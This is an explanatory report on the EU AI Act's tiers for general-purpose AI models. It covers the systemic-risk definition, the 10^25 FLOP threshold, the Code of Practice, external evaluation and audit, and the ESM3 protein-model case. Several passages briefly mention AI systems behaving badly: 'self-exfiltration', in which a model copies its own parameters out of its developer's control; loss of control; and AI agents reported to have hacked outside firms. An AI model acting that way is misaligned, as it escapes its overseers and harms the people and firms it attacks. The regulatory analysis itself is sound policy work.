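# Tiers of general-purpose AI regulation: systemic risk and external audit

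## Background: general-purpose models, systemic risk and outside checks

Tiered regulation of general-purpose AI puts heavier legal duties on some AI models, or on some of their developers, than on others. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, works this way, and so do newer California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced AI. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, mention three practical reasons for legislators to draw such lines: sparing small firms a disproportionate burden, providing the clarity of a fixed threshold, and directing enforcement at the most likely sources of harm. Some critics think the extra duties fall on the wrong models. Others object that companies have too much say over which harms they study, or that too few outsiders check the results.

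### Models, providers and training compute

Article 3(63) of the AI Act roughly defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Under Recital 97, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an "AI system". For example, a chatbot is a system, and the trained network that produces its answers is the model.

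The Act's phrase "significant generality" can't be measured directly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Evidence can override the test in either direction. A model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations is in scope, but one trained with the same number of operations only to transcribe speech is not. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will rely on them when it enforces these rules through its AI Office.

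Those arithmetic operations are the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is one calculation on numbers in the format that computers normally use for fractions and very large values. Training compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters (the internal values that a model adjusts as it learns) multiplied by the number of training examples, so doubling both roughly quadruples it. The Commission likes this measure because it combines model size and data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily, but concedes that it is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. The Act's upper tier uses a figure a hundred times higher, 10^25 FLOP.

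A provider is a company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. It can be headquartered anywhere. In its published answers on the guidelines, the European Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly to include downloads, paid access over the internet, models inside apps, and even internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A firm that adapts another's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute.

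### Three kinds of sorting

The word "tier" hides three separate decisions, and much of the argument over these laws comes from running them together.

Lawmakers have to decide which models or developers carry extra duties. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Most must also document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (systemic-risk model) must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

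The Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document of July 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act, details which harms those providers have to assess. Providers that sign it, called signatories, must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must assess any other risk only if their own identification process finds it to be systemic. This report calls the four "specified systemic risks", which is the Code's term, and the rest "other systemic risks". People sometimes informally call the two groups "primary" and "secondary" risks.

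Then there is the question of when somebody independent of the provider must verify something, and what.

A model can rank high on one of these scales and low on another. If a systemic-risk model produces discriminatory text and its provider concludes, after the identification process, that this is not a systemic risk, the Code requires no further analysis of it. Cyber offence is always on the Code's list of systemic risks, but a signatory may skip external evaluation for it when the model is "similarly safe or safer", which the Code uses to mean no more dangerous in that respect than a model already accepted. A stricter compute threshold would not change either outcome.

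The Code uses "systemic risk tiers" to mean levels of capability that a company defines in its own safety framework, for instance to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The term is confusing because these levels are unrelated to the legal tiers of models, so "risk level" is a clearer name for them.

### What makes a risk systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. According to Hacker and colleagues, it entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts, as when one bank's failure causes others to fail. The AI Act keeps some of that idea of spread but starts from the abilities of the most capable models. Its definition, in Article 3(65), has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full wording.

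There must first be a risk, which Article 3(2) defines as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, so a remote chance of mass death can count.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the yardstick moves whenever the frontier does. What "specific" means is the hardest question in the definition, and Hacker and colleagues work through three possible answers:

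- The kind of harm arises only with the most advanced models. Almost nothing would then qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The harm draws on an ability that the most advanced models have, even if lesser ones share it. Since writing text is such an ability, nearly everything would qualify, false statements and large-scale discrimination included.
- The harm is markedly more probable or more severe with the most advanced models than with lesser ones. Help with biological weapons would qualify if newer models gave an attacker substantially more of it.

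Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open than this, but they conclude that the comparison of degree is the correct reading of the Act as it stands. Their case is good, because the Act defines risk as a quantity, systemic risk rises with capability according to one of its recitals, and the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter took a similar view. In a statement published with the chapter in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy kept by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they urged the Commission to clarify that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. Their request suggests the point was not yet settled in July 2025.

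On this reading, a harm that old and new models cause to about the same degree is not systemic, however grave it is. Hacker and colleagues give the example of "nudification", the faking of sexual images of real people, which image models far from the frontier do well. They add that a model can drop out of the category because a better one has appeared, even though the older model is as dangerous as before. They do not object to placing heavy duties on only a few models, but they criticize the Act for building this limit into the meaning of systemic risk, as though less capable models could not cause any.

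The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The reference to the market is awkward because a rigged election or systematic discrimination may have little effect on trade. One could read the phrase as covering only economic effects, and the Act's legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise its internal market, gives that reading some support. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, but they admit that the wording does not settle the question. The narrow reading would, however, make the list of non-economic harms in the same sentence of the Act almost redundant.

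Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the provider through the companies that build on its model to the people who use their products. If a hiring tool, a lending tool and a content filter all use the same biased model, the same error appears in all three.

A model that makes up court cases can spread them through every legal product built on it, and the damage to the courts could be serious. But if last year's weaker model made up just as many, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, so the definition of systemic risk excludes it.

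Recital 110 of the Act paints a broader picture. Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation without creating duties of their own. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, counts among systemic risks major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes and to public or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists the concerns that international work on AI had identified by the time of the Act:

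- deliberate misuse, and unintended loss of control over models that do not follow human intent
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- models that use tools, control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- harmful bias and discrimination
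- disinformation and harm to privacy, with threats to democratic values and human rights
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city, field of activity or community

Under the recital, risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. It also depends on the model's reliability, fairness, security, autonomy and access to tools, how the provider releases it, and how easily users can remove its safeguards. The recital mentions bias and disinformation, but these fit poorly with the definition's requirement that a risk be specific to the frontier, since models of many sizes produce both. Policymakers can therefore cite the recital to include such harms in the upper tier, or the definition to keep the tier narrow.

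### Three kinds of outside check

In this field, "independent audit" can mean an outsider's examination of a model, the security around it, or the company's conduct. Each requires different skills.

An external evaluation tests the model. For example, a team of outside virologists measures how much a model with its safeguards removed would help a novice make a dangerous virus.

An outside security review tests the protection around the model: hired intruders try to copy its parameters from the company's servers.

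A compliance audit checks whether the company has followed the law or its own safety framework. An auditor might go through the records to see whether, before release, the company ran every test it had promised in its framework.

A good result in a model evaluation, security review or compliance audit implies little about the other two. A company can follow a weak framework to the letter, and a model that does well in the virologists' tests may sit on a poorly defended server, where a thief could steal it and train away its refusals. The Code requires external evaluation of systemic-risk models by default, with exceptions. It requires regular outside security reviews where a company's internal expertise is inadequate. It imposes no general duty to hire a compliance auditor. The signatory assesses its own adherence to its framework at least once a year, and the allocation of responsibilities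 includes third-party auditors only "if available".

The Code sometimes calls for an "independent external" person or firm, which it defines as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions.

### The standing of the Code and the timetable

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission states in its published answers on the Code that the Code imposes no obligations of its own. The obligations come from the Act and apply whether or not a developer signs. Most of the large developers have signed. The Commission's list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral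 AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Signing the Code gives a provider a limited advantage. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission issued an opinion on 1 August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of the Act's articles on general-purpose models. A provider that follows the Code can cite it as its means of compliance, and the Commission will focus on whether the provider is following it. A provider that does not sign must devise other means and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the advantage as a "presumption of conformity", but the Code's statement of objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, states that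 adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, the AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had kept every commitment and still broken the Act.

The duties took effect before they could be enforced. Providers have had to comply for any model first placed on the market on or after 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith.

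Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office describes technical talks with providers as its first choice, with these formal powers for cases where talks are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, after AI agents had hacked outside firms.

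Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change this date, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. The later deadline covers OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already on sale in July 2025 when the experts behind the safety chapter gave them as examples of systemic-risk models.

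## How the EU AI Act sorts models into two tiers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model enters the Act's upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and a provider that disagrees has to make the case.

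### The capability test and the presumption

Article 51(1)(a) calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" to judge a model's capabilities, including benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). It doesn't name any. The European Commission can add them by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but the text on its *Article 51* page, as of 27 July 2026, still contains only the compute figure.

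Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or if it makes a large enough modification to someone else's upper-tier model. A model trained with only 8 × 10^24 FLOP would meet neither condition, even if it equalled the best models on every benchmark. It may well have high-impact capabilities in the legal sense, which would put it in the upper tier, but there is no agreed test to show this. The Commission would probably have to designate the model itself.

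The training-compute threshold can also include models that don't meet the capability test. The Commission treats "high-impact" as a level that rises with the best models, but the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission amends it. A training run of a size that was exceptional when the Act passed may be ordinary a few years later, but the resulting model still starts in the upper tier, and its provider has to ask for it to be removed.

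### Counting the operations

The guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute. For large language models of the "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model reads. The factor of six arises because running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

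Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens comes out differently:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so the difference in compute comes from their size. The smaller model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, and the larger at about 4 trillion.

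The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

A provider multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they run (L), their peak speed (H) and the share of that speed they achieve on average (U). In one worked example, the European Commission puts the peak speed of an H100, a widely used AI chip, at 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

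Either way the result is an estimate, and the Commission accepts an error margin of 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have a model whose true figure is 1.04 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions and, if its first estimate falls below the threshold, keep monitoring its compute use.

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data that isn't publicly available. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it starts from another model's parameters, it also counts the compute that produced them.

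Providers can leave safety testing, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers while it learns, out of their compute count. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent, then distil it into a small model that stays below the threshold. If the company sells access to the parent, the parent is also in the upper tier. If it keeps the parent in-house, the parent's status depends on which internal uses the Act covers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies can't assume such models are out of scope, which fits the Commission's view that some internal uses amount to placing a model on the market.

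The Commission also treats everything a provider builds from one large initial training run, before or after release, as the same model. Later training therefore adds to the running total, and a model can cross the threshold after release.

Whatever the doubts about compute as a measure, a company can work it out before training begins, and the notification rules rely on this.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

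The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so the guidelines call for them to estimate the total compute before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks begin then, possibly many months before there is a model to test. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, for instance 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

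A provider that doesn't notify the Commission risks a fine. The Commission can also designate the model once it finds out, and the upper-tier duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

A provider can use the same notification to argue that its model should "exceptionally" stay out of the upper tier because of its specific characteristics. The most natural argument is that the model used a lot of compute without joining the most advanced group. The European Commission expects benchmark results as evidence or, if training isn't finished, forecasts of them. It strongly advises adding anything else that bears on capability:

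- the model's architecture, its number of parameters and its number of training examples
- how the provider selected and processed the data, and how it trained the model
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- the tools it is likely to use, and how much text it can take in at once

The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and consider how far its compute exceeds the threshold. A provider has a much better chance with a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and middling scores than with one at 10^26 FLOP.

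The Commission does not let a provider avoid the upper tier by pointing to its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safeguards count towards meeting the duties once the model is in the tier. This seems right, since an exemption based on safeguards would remove the duty to test whether they work.

A provider that contests the presumption is still bound by the duties from the time the model met the condition, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end only when the provider is told of the decision. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft of the decision, respond to it and consult the file. Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model on other grounds.

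### Designation by the Commission

The second route exists mainly for models that the compute figure misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It has to consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces:

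- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes for it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, including unusual ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, with attention to the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
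- whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach
- the number of registered end-users

The Act does not weight these criteria and leaves the overall assessment to the European Commission. In its published answers on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP could therefore be placed in the upper tier if it works well as an agent.

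Reach is one of the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That presumption can be rebutted and covers only this criterion, so the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the upper tier. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, creates a presumption that the model belongs there.

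The wording of Article 51 gives the Commission a respectable case for designating a model for its reach alone, though the provider would have a serious argument in court. Suppose a cheap model, well behind the frontier, handles customer complaints for 50,000 European firms, so one flaw in it could affect millions of people. Article 51(1)(b) refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and Recital 111 also treats reach as an alternative to capability. The European Commission's general explanation of the Act includes risks from "other models that have an equivalent impact". But the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) published by the Commission's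 research service, examines the reach criterion.

If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the provider's duties begin when it learns of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

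### What each tier owes

The duties build on one another, with a partial exemption for open-source models in the lower tier.

| Duty | Lower tier | Lower tier, open-source | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
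| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of the model | No | No | Yes, above the compute threshold |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

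The lower-tier duties are mostly about information. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the technical documentation must describe how the provider trained and tested the model, along with the results, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The documentation for other companies helps them meet their own obligations under the Act. For example, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on a model needs to know the model's limits. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' reservations against the use of their work.

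The upper-tier duties, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, concern what the model might do. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" that come from the model's development, release or use. Because development is included, the provider may have to deal with a risk before any customer has access to the model.

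Article 55 also requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the guidelines, these incidents include serious security breaches, such as theft of the model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025.

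Article 55 doesn't specify who must carry out the evaluations, so a company can use its own staff under the Act. Any expectation that outsiders take part comes from the Code. The article also doesn't name particular risks or set an acceptable level for them.

### Open-source models

The open-source exemption rests on the idea that a developer who publishes a model has already been open about it. Anyone can inspect the parameters, so requiring the developer to document the model for others would add less. But publication reveals little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the copyright policy and the summary of training data remain compulsory.

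The conditions are strict enough that many models loosely called "open" will fail at least one. The licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the developer must publish the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission doesn't accept a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use, or one that requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The developer also can't charge for the model, either directly or by offering it only on a platform that charges for access or shows advertisements. The developer may sell optional support, and may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights if the restriction is proportionate.

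An open licence doesn't reduce the duties in the upper tier. The 405-billion-parameter model above, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be subject to every duty in the table even under the most generous licence. There is a good reason for this, since a developer can't recall downloaded copies, which makes testing before release more important. The cybersecurity duty fits less well, because protecting parameters from theft achieves little after the developer has given them away.

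### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is a rough indicator of such a change.

A third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model and 2.1 × 10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The amounts differ by a factor of six, but under the formula both correspond to roughly 5 trillion tokens of further training, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. The Commission therefore chose a relative threshold, since a fixed amount of compute would have caught modest changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones.

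If the modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, it must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold: about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the upper tier, or 3.3 × 10^22 if it isn't. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this lowers the limit from 5 trillion tokens to about 80 billion. A much smaller company can therefore end up with a provider's duties because the original developer kept its compute secret.

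In the lower tier, the new provider must document its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. In the upper tier, the modified model also counts as a systemic-risk model, so the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the evaluation, risk, incident and security duties. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

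A modifier can also move a lower-tier model into the upper tier. If a company trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 9 trillion tokens, it would exceed the one-third limit. The count includes the compute used to train the original model, so the total would be slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, which would put the company's model in the upper tier.

A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the 405-billion-parameter model, more than it takes to bring a new model into the upper tier, and still stay below the one-third limit. A short training run that removes a model's safeguards might change its risks a great deal while using very little compute. The general test of "significant change" could in principle cover both cases, but a company that relies on the one-third figure would conclude that it has no obligations. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach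 the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### Changing the threshold, and the position in late 2026

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also add benchmarks and, under Article 52(4), rewrite the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object to such an act and can extend this by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power. Otherwise the power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

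It isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. Recital 111 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust it. Better algorithms let a company reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP affordable for more companies, including some far behind the leaders, which is a reason to raise it. Adding benchmarks, as the recital also recommends, would ease this problem because classification would no longer depend on compute alone.

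By 27 July 2026, the Commission had neither changed the original threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the official text nor added benchmarks to it, and there is no sign of a change since.

The Digital Omnibus, the amendment to the AI Act that took effect on that date, also left the tiers unchanged. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends neither Articles 51 to 55 nor Annex XIII. It does change some related provisions. Article 56(6) used to let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU, as the 2025 guidelines describe. The new version omits this power, so the Commission has lost one way to extend the Code to companies that refuse to sign it.

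The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, and appoint independent external experts and auditors to assist it. These new powers concern the systems, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still follows separate rules.

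It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model, though it has had the power to do so since 2 August 2025. Article 52(6) requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but its page on that article links only to the 2025 guidelines. Without a list, outsiders have to infer a model's tier by estimating its compute, which many developers don't disclose.

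The technical standards that should eventually specify the upper-tier duties are also missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet asked the European standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models. Only compliance with such standards would give providers a legal presumption that they meet the Act's requirements. For now, the Commission refers providers to the Code of Practice.

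## Whether training compute picks out the right models: the ESM3 case

A fixed compute threshold can miss dangerous models or catch harmless ones, and critics say the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP does both. The most detailed argument that it misses a dangerous model concerns ESM3, a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that EvolutionaryScale should have the upper-tier duties, but concludes, despite its title, that the current rules don't impose them.

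### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. ESM3 handles sequence, shape and function together by breaking all three into tokens, much as a language model does with text, and learning to fill in the missing ones. A user enters whatever is known, such as part of a sequence or a keyword for the desired function, and the model predicts the rest. By repeating this, the user can test thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

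The three ESM3 models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest, while EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through its own online service, which has safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because it is the one an attacker could most easily copy and run.

They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the usual formula:

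6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

To reach the published compute figure with the downloadable version, the developers would have had to go through the data about 165 times. The formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the 98-billion-parameter model, so the published figure probably belongs to that model. The downloadable version is therefore probably well below the 10^23 FLOP in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model, and only the largest version is clearly above it.

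### Whether a protein model is general-purpose

Only a general-purpose model can enter the upper tier, so Qureshi and colleagues check ESM3 against each part of the Act's definition. Other software can build on ESM3, for example by ranking the proteins it proposes. ESM3 also performs several different tasks: it invents sequences, predicts structures, finds sequences that fold into a given shape, labels a protein's function and refines designs step by step. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means without human labels, and even the smallest ESM3 model meets the parameter threshold.

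The Act doesn't address generality within a single field, so it is unclear whether several tasks in protein science make up a "wide range". ESM3 produces proteins, whereas Recital 99 gives text, audio, images and video as its examples. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, on the ground that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities", and they list models of weather or physical systems as out of scope.

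Qureshi and colleagues correctly answer that the guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, but they don't supply the limit that their own reading needs. If doing several things within one field were enough to make a model general, a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms would qualify, and the word "general" would exclude very little.

They also cite two points in Annex XIII: its mention of biological sequences, and its reference to the state of the art, which ESM3 represents in protein design. Both come from one of the seven criteria. The mention of biological sequences suggests that legislators were thinking of biology, though it would also fit a chatbot that can read DNA. A bigger problem is that designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and it is not obvious that being the best at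 protein design meets that requirement.

### The evidence of danger

Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 is dangerous using a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen. They rate how plausibly ESM3 would make each step easier, using the terms "likely", "realistic possibility" and "unlikely" from British intelligence assessment. They find that ESM3 could help with four steps: designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon.

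They rely on earlier mathematical work by Sandberg and Nelson to argue that making several steps easier matters even if none becomes easy. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each of seven independent steps, and so a one-in-ten-million chance overall. Doubling the chance at four of them makes overall success 16 times as likely, but the attacker still succeeds only about once in 600,000 attempts. Someone who can't get into a laboratory still has no chance.

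This is the weakest part of the argument. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also concede that the chain combines the hardest practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, into a single step. They don't measure how much ESM3 would add to the tools an attacker already has, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. The paper establishes that somebody should test such models, but it doesn't show that ESM3 poses a systemic risk.

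Their proposed remedies are:

- The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3.
- It could revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language condition or by adding a test for generality within a field.
- Legislators could amend Article 51 so that a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria can be designated whether or not it is general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

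They prefer immediate designation combined with new guidelines. An amendment would be slower but cleaner, because it would not require stretching the meaning of "general". None of these measures would do much about copies of the open version that people have already downloaded.

The main thing keeping ESM3 out of the systemic-risk tier is the requirement that a model be general-purpose. ESM3 would still have to meet that requirement if the Commission cut the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 FLOP. The current threshold also misses biology models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, searched for any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none.

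### Too many models

The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the opposite worry, that the threshold would cover too many models. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, they said they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They thought the threshold might have been right when only a handful of models exceeded it, but pointed to estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

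Besides limiting the duties to frontier-specific risks, they suggested updating the threshold, giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest it, and exploring measures other than compute, including capability. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the chairs had publicly favoured moving the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

The chairs made their assumption about the number of providers, but most published figures count models. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out, in a list that ends in mid-2025. The 33 models came from 12 developers, some of which may not offer their models in the EU. The number of providers in mid-2025 was therefore still within the range the chairs had assumed.

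Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models up to 2028. They expected the total computing power used for AI to grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of a detailed outside forecast (3.4) and the historical growth of training compute (6.3). They assigned 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

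| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

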